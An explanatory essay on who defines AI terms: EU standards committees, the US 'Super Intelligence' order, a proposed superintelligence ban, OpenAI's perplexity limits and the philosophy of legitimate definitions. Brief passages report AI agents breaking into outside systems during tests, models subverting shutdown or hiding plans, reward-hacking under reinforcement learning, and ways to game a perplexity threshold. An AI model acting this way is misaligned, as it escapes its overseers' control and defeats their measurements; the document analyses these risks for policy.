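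In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). This would not have helped much here, because the Commission's first request and the forecast publication date are already slightly less than four years apart. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" in place of a missing standard. The AI Act already provides for these, but in February the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any.

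### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal each other's names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or whom others had named as members, and added a few from other sources, such as conference pages. It found 143 people in total.

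| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

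In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority but called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. It also wrote that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. A year later, however, the Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

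Neither count establishes what share of JTC 21 comes from business. If the committee had 200 members, the study missed 57 of them. Corporations and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee (78 of 200) if none of those 57 came from business, and 68% if all of them did. The survey's results are on a platform that the public can't access, and some of the "independents" could be consultants whom the study counted as business.

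### Who can afford to take part, and who votes

Many members contribute little. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. The national standards bodies cast the final votes, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Each body forms its position in a national committee, and its delegates must follow that position.

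This favours companies with offices in many countries. A small German company can join the German committee, but Google can join several and argue for the same position in each. Interviewees also suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. One expert remembered people from seven countries making very similar points, and later realised that they "all have the same line manager".

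The national committees whose membership is public have few people to argue against industry. Civil society accounted for 4% of members in France and 2 of 89 in the UK, which still takes part despite Brexit. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the agreed national position, but a delegation head can still influence how that position is reached and how firmly the delegation defends it.

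Taking part requires time, travel and, in many countries, a membership fee. One person from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but none of them can vote. The consumer group, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation receives €366,000, and this money has to cover standards on every subject.

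These groups have some influence inside JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group that handles the risk management standard, and the trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public comment stage, a committee website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers in their reply to the Ombudsman, which the Commission attached to its own answer. They described this as more than they usually do.

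People closer to industry accept part of the criticism. Kilian and colleagues also report unequal participation and influence, and they worry that the cost of complying with standards will keep start-ups out of the market. Hallensleben acknowledged that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. The Commission refused to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why consultants can't disclose who pays them.

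Large companies clearly have better access to the process than anyone else, but they seem to have lost on the definition of risk. The European draft does not use the definition in ISO/IEC 42001, which the American companies reportedly wanted. The case for industry influence is stronger at ISO, where a Huawei vice-president chaired the AI committee and, according to an expert on the committee, nobody challenged the organisational definition until JTC 21 did. But that definition came from ISO 31000, which ISO wrote for organisations of every kind, so technology companies didn't invent it to weaken AI rules.

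Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of delaying JTC 21 on purpose. The delay gave providers of high-risk systems more time before the rules apply, but companies would benefit from that whether or not they caused it. Nobody has published evidence that the delay was deliberate.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU used a different process for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. It relies instead on the voluntary Code of Practice, under which companies set their own capability tiers.

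The Commission appointed independent chairs to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions in its first consultation.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. It predicted that these mainly American companies would do most of the work. The complaint dates from January 2025, six months before the Code was finished, and the prediction overstates the companies' role, since the chairs wrote the text. Meeting companies separately also makes sense, because they may not want to discuss their security measures in front of competitors. But the workshops let the companies that the Code would regulate argue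 their case without other participants there to respond.

| | Risk management standard (prEN 18228) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts from national standards bodies | Independent chairs whom the Commission appointed |
| Large companies' advantage | Places on several national committees | Separate workshops with the chairs |
| Drafts open to the public | One, at the comment stage, usually for sale | Three, free online |
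| Who asked for which change | Working documents are confidential | Unclear for the private workshops |
| Legal effect of following it | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission approves it | No presumption of conformity |

Outsiders can trace changes more easily in the Code, because the Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. For example, the first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final Code names only four risks that providers of models with systemic risk must always assess, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although these providers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

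A civil rights group could notice that change between drafts and object to it in time, though the drafts would not show whether a company had asked for it or the chairs had decided to concentrate on catastrophes. The group would have trouble seeing a similar change in prEN 18228. If an early working draft had set a limit on unfair rejections and a later one had removed it, only people with access to the committee's documents would know.

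### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies sell the standards that CEN and CENELEC produce, and they rely on the income. Some let the public read a draft for free during the comment period, but people usually have to pay. A rejected job applicant would probably most want to read the definition of "acceptable risk", but one seller's free preview of prEN 18228 ends partway through that entry.

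This causes a legal problem, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the court ruled for the non-profits. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law free of charge, and that this public interest overrides the commercial one.

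The ruling should cover EN 18286, now that its reference is in the Official Journal, but probably not the draft prEN 18228. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published in the Journal, and that the ruling therefore doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing these would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was less certain. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission's reading is plausible, but it gives the public a right to read the text for free only when it is too late to change it.

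Anjinho closed the inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. She also suggested how it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had already told her that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations responsible for their own rules of procedure.

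## Three rival definitions of "superintelligence"

The EU's standards committee has spent more than three years on its vocabulary. By contrast, in September 2026 President Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI and about a week later ordered the government to use it. That autumn, two members of Congress proposed a legal definition of superintelligence, and OpenAI's leaders suggested a way to measure how close AI is getting to it.

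### The older meaning

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made "superintelligence" the usual word. In his 2014 book of that name, he defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

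This definition requires a machine to outperform humans by a wide margin across a broad range of fields. A chess program that beats every human player isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A machine that only matched the best specialist in every field wouldn't qualify either.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes a system that thinks like a person but much faster, so the machine doesn't need to have ideas that no person could have. If it worked 1,000 times as fast as a good engineer, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day. His definition also includes a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation.

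Researchers still use the word in roughly this sense. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to something less powerful than superintelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead compares an AI with a well-educated adult, scoring it on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27%.

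Google DeepMind researchers put both ideas on one scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. It is superintelligent only if it outperforms everyone. People still need to agree on a set of tasks before they can apply the scale.

### The president's definition

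Executive Order 14434 defines "Super Intelligence" as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the main federal AI statute, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Congress adapted that broad definition from the OECD.

A spam filter and a program that predicts when a lift will need servicing therefore both count as Super Intelligence under the order, though they fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

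The White House justified the change by arguing that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and allow people to achieve things that used to be impossible. Stanciuc reported that Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used the word in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. It can also mean man-made, as in artificial light, but many people hear it as "fake".

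This reason supports a new name for frontier systems, but the order applies the name to all AI. That includes lift-maintenance programs, which aren't more capable in 2026 just because chatbots are.

The only consultation the order mentions is a poll of Trump's followers on Truth Social. They could choose "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", but could not vote to keep "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump also posted a copy of the order signed by six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Their signatures do not add to the order's legal force, but they make it look as if the industry accepts the new name.

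The borrowed definition was supposed to be temporary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" in legislative language. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, he also had to consider changes to the statutes that now refer to AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, and Giella's article of 6 December still uses the old statute to explain the term. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, but only Congress could make it law.

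In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the new definition to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech, he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and opposed new international bodies that could hold back innovation. These policy goals offer little help in deciding which systems should count as superintelligent.

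### Two vocabularies

The order applies to new documents. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, so both "AI" and "SI" will appear in federal files for years. Dickey, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, warns that the two terms may mean the same thing in some settings but not in others.

Suppose a software company sells 12 products that meet the statutory definition of AI, and two of them use a frontier model. A federal agency asks for a list of its SI products, and a state asks for a list of its AI products. Today both lists should have 12 entries. If Congress later defined "super intelligence" to cover only frontier models, the federal list would shrink to two. An old questionnaire that used the term "SI" would then be ambiguous unless it included a date or a definition.

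Wiley raises a similar concern about technical standards, which companies use in many countries and which still refer to AI. NIST says it is updating its communications to include the new term. Its vocabulary can stay consistent with the OECD's and ISO's as long as the definition stays the same, but foreign readers will have to learn that NIST uses "super intelligence" for what everyone else calls "AI".

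The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Newsom signed one that keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so they will have to deal with both orders.

Congress may also refuse to use "SI" for AI in general. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, promised in early December that it would not do so from 2027, though he can't speak for all of Congress. He made an exception for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which preserves the older meaning.

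Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), whose acronym depends on the term.

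Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". The order gives him no way to punish private companies for using it, but they have some reason to adopt the new term when they write to the government. A Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has already issued guidance on how companies should comply with AI law.

### Losing a warning

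The most serious objection to the new name is that it makes "superintelligence" less useful as a warning. If someone argues that no company should build superintelligence, a reader who knows the older meaning will picture a machine far more capable than any person, but a reader who learned the word from federal websites may picture the chatbot on their phone. To that second reader, the warning would sound either absurd, because the chatbot seems fairly harmless, or too late, because it already exists.

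Lawyers can avoid most of the confusion, because a statute can define its own terms and an executive order doesn't change them. Researchers can write "artificial superintelligence". The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and Trump writes it as two, but they sound the same. The confusion is likely to be worst in speeches, news reports and opinion polls, where people rarely give definitions.

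The official definition could also affect the government's own warnings. If federal testers found that a model greatly outperformed people in nearly every field, they could not report that AI had become superintelligent, because AI would already count as superintelligent under that definition. They would need another term for what many researchers consider the most dangerous event in the history of AI.

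The new name could instead make some people more cautious about ordinary AI, because they may find "super intelligence" more alarming than "artificial intelligence". Trump said of the technology on 4 December, "It might be too super", and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

The administration could have addressed its reasonable complaint about "artificial" with a name such as "machine intelligence", which had no other important use. Instead it chose "super", a word that already marked a limit some people want to set. Companies benefit when the word for something a law might forbid becomes praise for their products. There is no evidence that they asked for this, and the order's definition doesn't exempt them from any law.

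### A ban that might cover today's models

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. One is how its abilities compare with those of humans, and the other is whether it could take power away from humanity.

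The comparison test covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This standard is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because the system only has to match people, and only across a broad range. It is closer to what most researchers call AGI.

The summary doesn't specify which humans to use for the comparison. If "human" means an ordinary adult, leading models almost certainly meet the test, since they already write, translate, summarise, program and answer exam questions at least as well. If it means the best specialists, the answer is less clear. In April Anthropic still found Claude Mythos Preview weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, but later models are stronger and may soon meet this standard too.

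Suppose testers compare a model with people in ten fields of mental work. The model beats the median professional in seven fields, and in two of those it beats everyone in the world. It does worse than the median professional in the other three.

| Definition | Is the model superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Yes | It is AI |
| Sanders-Casar bill, if "human" means a typical professional | Probably | Seven fields out of ten is plausibly a "broad range" |
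| Sanders-Casar bill, if "human" means the best specialist | Probably not | It beats everyone in only two fields |
| Google DeepMind's levels | No, but it is "competent" AGI | It beats the median in most fields but outperforms everyone in only two |
| Bostrom | No | Two fields are far from "virtually all" |

The bill also covers a system that people can "easily" modify to meet the test. Without this clause, a company could build a forbidden system, switch off a few abilities, and sell it legally to customers who would switch them back on. But a change that is easy for a company with 500 engineers may be impossible for a hobbyist, and the summary doesn't specify who must find it easy.

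These gaps matter because the penalties are severe. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also create a cabinet-level agency whose duties would include supervising the destruction of artificial superintelligence. If today's leading models met the definition, the agency would have to destroy tools that a very large number of people use every day.

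Sanders and Casar probably don't intend that. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency has set clear rules, after which companies could presumably resume. A pause would make little sense for models that were already permanently illegal. American courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and they tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A judge would therefore have good reasons to look for a narrower meaning. But a developer would have to decide what the law means before any judge did, and could go to prison for getting it wrong.

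The sponsors could fix this by copying Bostrom's wording. Supporters of a ban could reasonably object that a ban starting at Bostrom's level may come too late. A system that only matches the best AI researchers could help build a much more powerful one, and by then people might be unable to stop it. That is an argument for starting the ban at AGI, and the bill would be clearer if it used that name and specified which people and tasks the comparison covers.

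### Testing for disempowerment

The bill's other test covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This test applies regardless of how the system compares with people. An AI that wrote poor essays but could take over the world's computer networks would qualify, as it should if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

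No public evidence suggests that a current model could do this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. A model would have to get past many such defenders at once, keep its plan going for months, and stop people from switching off its hardware.

The word "undermining" could broaden the test, since a model that helped to hack a federal agency or spread false election results would arguably undermine the government. However, the summary mentions undermining the government as a way of disempowering humanity, so an attack that caused a week of disruption should not meet it.

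A regulator would struggle to apply this test, since nobody can safely let an AI try to disempower humanity to see whether it can. Shanghai AI Laboratory had the same problem with its red line for self-replication. Testers could instead measure the abilities a takeover would need, such as hacking, copying itself and hiding its plans, but someone would still have to set a limit for each.

The new agency would also have the more practical task of monitoring frontier systems throughout their life for dangerous capabilities and supervising the removal of those capabilities. The examples in the summary are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The models that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 showed that they could carry out such attacks. Under this part of the bill, their developers would have had to remove that ability, even if the models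 were not superintelligent. Removing it may be difficult because the same skills let a model find and repair security flaws.

### Measuring the distance from people

Industry leaders tend to describe superintelligence as a matter of degree. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella reported. The number has no clear meaning without a scale for measuring intelligence and capability.

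OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a scale on 30 November. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

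Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage and has the model assign a probability to each possible next token. The tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and repeats this for the whole passage:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

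If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, each logarithm is about −1.386. The average negative logarithm is therefore 1.386, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a correct token a very low probability. If a model gives three correct tokens a probability of 0.9 each and a fourth only 0.001, its perplexity for the four is about 6.1. That is worse than the perplexity of 4 for a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4.

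Perplexity is an awkward way to compare AI with people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Models therefore passed the human level on this scale years ago, when nobody considered them superintelligent. The companies could not set a limit just above human performance, so they would have to choose a perplexity on some other basis, such as a fixed improvement over the best current model.

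### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity can miss improvements in a model's abilities. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on a set of web pages and solves 20% of some difficult programming tasks. After reinforcement learning it solves 60% of the tasks, but its perplexity on the web pages rises to 4.2 because it has learned to write like a helpful assistant instead of an average website. Judged by perplexity, the model has become slightly less capable. Perplexity on a fixed text also doesn't measure how much a model's answers improve when it has more time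 to reason or can use a web browser.

A limit on perplexity might give companies an incentive to improve their models in ways that are harder to control. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without crossing it. Many safety researchers consider reinforcement learning riskier than training a model to predict text, because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them by cheating.

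Companies usually want a good score on a test, but here they would want a bad one. A developer could get one by making its model spread its probabilities more evenly. If the model halved the probability it gave to every correct token, from 1/4 to 1/8, its perplexity would double from 4 to 8. The model might still rank the possible tokens in the same order and write much the same answers.

Even honest companies could report different perplexities for equally good models, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and each needs 500 bits to correct its predictions. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, so it needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4 (2²). The other divides it into 200 longer tokens, so it needs 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7 (2^2.5).

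An outside tester could deal with some of these problems. Measuring bits per character gives both models the same score, 0.5. A tester can also adjust the probabilities to undo simple flattening, choose a secret text that nobody has trained on, and measure the model before reinforcement learning begins. A developer that trained its model to do badly only on texts that looked like a test would be harder to catch. These fixes also wouldn't make perplexity reflect what the model learns later.

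### What perplexity is still good for

Perplexity has some advantages over existing measures. METR is short of long tasks for measuring time horizons, but text to predict is plentiful. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which the EU's and California's compute thresholds don't capture.

It is also fairly predictable. Kaplan led the best-known research on this, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Ten times as much computing power reduced the average negative log-probability by about 11%. For a model with a perplexity of 4, that would mean a drop from 1.386 to about 1.235, which lowers the perplexity to about 3.4. The exact rate differs for newer models, but a developer can still estimate before a training run whether the model will cross a limit. California's expert group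 wanted a threshold that developers could check in advance like this.

Nobody knows, however, what a fall in perplexity from 4 to 3.4 means for safety, since it might bring no new dangerous ability or several at once. Perplexity could therefore work as an early trigger for closer testing before deployment when a model predicts text much better than its predecessors. It would not work as a definition of superintelligence, because a company could build a system far more capable than any person without crossing the perplexity threshold.

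OpenAI's proposal is not binding unless companies agree to it or a government adopts it. It is more flexible than the Sanders-Casar ban. A company could pass each limit once its safeguards were good enough, but someone would have to judge the safeguards. If the companies did this themselves, the limits would have the same weakness as their existing capability thresholds.

### AGI by contract

OpenAI had already fixed the meaning of a similar term, AGI, in private. Its early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so it could in effect end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that the milestone had been reached.

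The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition. They would treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum its early investors were entitled to.

This is the easiest of these definitions to test, since accountants can estimate profits, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system that a billion people pay for and nothing from a brilliant system that it gives away. The figure made sense in the contract because it protected the investors' return, and only Microsoft and OpenAI had to accept it.

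OpenAI and Microsoft have since made the definition of AGI less important. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. In April 2026 they also agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would not depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so little money now seems to depend on what "AGI" means.

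## What entitles an institution to define a term

OpenAI and Microsoft could define AGI however they liked, because only the two of them had to accept the result. A law or a technical standard affects many people who never agreed to its wording. They may reasonably ask why the institution that wrote it should get to define its terms. Philosophers and political scientists have offered several answers.

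### Deferring to experts

Most people use the word "gold" without being able to tell gold from a good imitation. People who wear or sell gold rings rely on the few who know how to test the metal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, called this the division of linguistic labour. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other speakers could identify them. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He also noted that some words, such as "chair", don't depend on this division of labour.

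On Putnam's account, the public can talk about "frontier models" without being able to recognise one, as long as somebody can. But his examples are mostly substances and species. Chemists could discover what gold is because it had its atomic structure before anyone had a word for it, whereas nobody can discover how many deaths make an incident "critical" in that way.

Chemists can measure how much gold a ring contains, but chemistry doesn't settle how much it must contain to be sold as gold. British law sets the minimum at 37.5%, while German jewellers also sell gold rings that are only one-third gold.

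Putnam's argument therefore gives experts a strong claim to decide whether a particular model meets a definition, but a weaker claim to decide where the definition should draw the line. The second claim would be stronger if researchers found a natural break, such as a level of ability above which models suddenly became much harder to control, because a sensible definition should follow that break.

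### Choosing between experts

Deferring to experts is harder when they disagree, as researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory did about self-replication. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between them: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copied each other. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim starts with even odds, one endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An endorsement from a second, equally reliable expert who judges independently raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman shows that they stay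 there no matter how many such followers agree.

Most official definitions of "AI system" draw on the OECD's, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the wording is good. It is still some evidence, because the EU's negotiators examined the text and could have rejected it.

On bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies fund research on their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knew nothing about oncology would have had good reason to ask who had funded a study.

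Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide to which experts to trust. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can check on the day whether the astronomer was right. Outsiders can also check some of AI developers' predictions, such as how well a model will do on a public test, but the developers' most important claims are harder to check. If a company judges that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon and no attack follows, the company may have been right, or nobody may have tried.

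### Why a legal duty needs more than expertise

Suppose a regulator must choose the test score at which developers have to pay for an outside audit, and every expert agrees on the effects of two possible cutoffs. With a cutoff of 60, twenty developers would pay $1 million each, and the audits would catch both dangerous models on the market. With a cutoff of 80, only five developers would pay, but the audits would miss one of those models.

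The lower cutoff costs $15 million more and catches one more dangerous model. Whether that is worth it depends on how much danger people should have to live with and who should pay to reduce it. An expert at testing models has no special authority on either question. Economists could estimate what people would pay to avoid the danger, but someone would still have to decide whether willingness to pay is the right measure, since it gives more weight to the rich.

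In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) argues that because a government's decisions bind people, ultimately by force, the arguments for them must show why people have a moral duty to obey even when they would prefer not to. He divides these arguments into input-oriented and output-oriented ones. Input-oriented arguments appeal to participation, holding that people should obey because the rules express what they or their representatives wanted. Output-oriented arguments appeal to results, and hold that people should obey because the rules solve problems they couldn't solve alone and protect them from abuse.

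Expertise mostly helps with results, and Scharpf later wrote that he would give results priority. Someone still has to decide which results to aim for, so this priority doesn't leave the decision to experts. Scharpf also notes that private associations have little power of their own. They depend on voluntary compliance or act "in the shadow of the state", whose laws and courts they need when members refuse to comply. Standards bodies are in much the same position.

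Participation is also harder to arrange when a decision affects people who had no vote. Scharpf's example is German interest rates that led to job losses in France. Similarly, only Californians elected the legislators who wrote the state's definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition helps determine what the rest of the world learns about models used worldwide.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt adds a standard, "throughput", for what happens between participation and results. It covers whether the process is efficient, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Good procedure can't make up for bad results or a lack of participation, a point she repeats in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), but biased or corrupt procedure makes people doubt everything else. If consultants on a standards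 committee don't disclose who pays them, readers have a reason to distrust even a sound definition.

In *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Bowker and Star (1999) argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider unavoidable but dangerous. In 1997, for example, the US government decided to let people choose more than one race on official forms. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington for the change, but many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared it would blur distinctions that important policies relied on. A demographer could have predicted how the change would affect the statistics but could not have settled which group's concern mattered more.

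Bowker and Star's argument also complicates the idea of capture, because outside pressure sometimes improves an expert body's definitions. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied it vigorously. Unlike ordinary industry lobbyists, these advocates represented the people the label harmed and were not trying to escape a duty to protect someone else.

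Even if every definition leaves out someone's concerns, that alone can't show which definition to choose. California's incident clause excludes a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, while a broader clause would burden developers with more reports. Someone still has to weigh that exclusion against the added burden.

### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers faced a purer version of the problem in 2006, because no legal duty depended on the answer. With better telescopes, they had found many icy bodies beyond Neptune, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which oversees astronomical names, had never defined "planet".

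*IAU Planet Definition Committee* (Ekers and Gingerich, 2006) describes how the International Astronomical Union drafted a definition of "planet". A working group of planetary scientists agreed on the science but not on social and cultural questions such as Pluto's status. The union's executive then appointed a committee of seven, whose backgrounds also included history, writing and education. The committee agreed unanimously that a planet is basically a round object orbiting the Sun. The union published this draft on 16 August. It would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon, for a total of 12 planets.

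Astronomers at the IAU's assembly in Prague objected to the draft, and the IAU amended it. The version they voted on eight days later added the criterion that a planet must have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto hasn't, because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The IAU (2006) didn't count the votes on the main definition because the majority was so large. A separate resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new category passed by 237 votes to 157, and a proposed name for that category failed by 183 to 186.

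More than 2,500 astronomers attended the assembly, but most did not take part in the vote on its last day. Alan Stern, who led the NASA mission to Pluto, complained in *Pluto Demoted* that only 424 of some 10,000 professional astronomers, about 4%, had been allowed to vote. He called the result "a farce". He also pointed out that Jupiter shares its orbit with tens of thousands of asteroids, so on a literal reading it hasn't cleared its neighbourhood either.

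Stern was right that the wording is vague, but this makes little difference in our solar system. Each of the eight planets far outweighs everything else in its orbital zone and Pluto does not, so any reasonable reading of "cleared" separates Pluto from the planets. The definition has worked less well elsewhere because it covers only bodies that orbit the Sun. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) explains that the union had to adopt a separate working definition for planets around other stars in 2018.

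The dispute has since become political. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, testified to a Senate committee on 28 April 2026 (Wong, *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, 2026). Isaacman said he was "very much in the camp of 'Make Pluto a Planet Again'" (Pearson, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, 2026). His main motive is national honour, according to n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026), since Pluto was the only planet an American had discovered.

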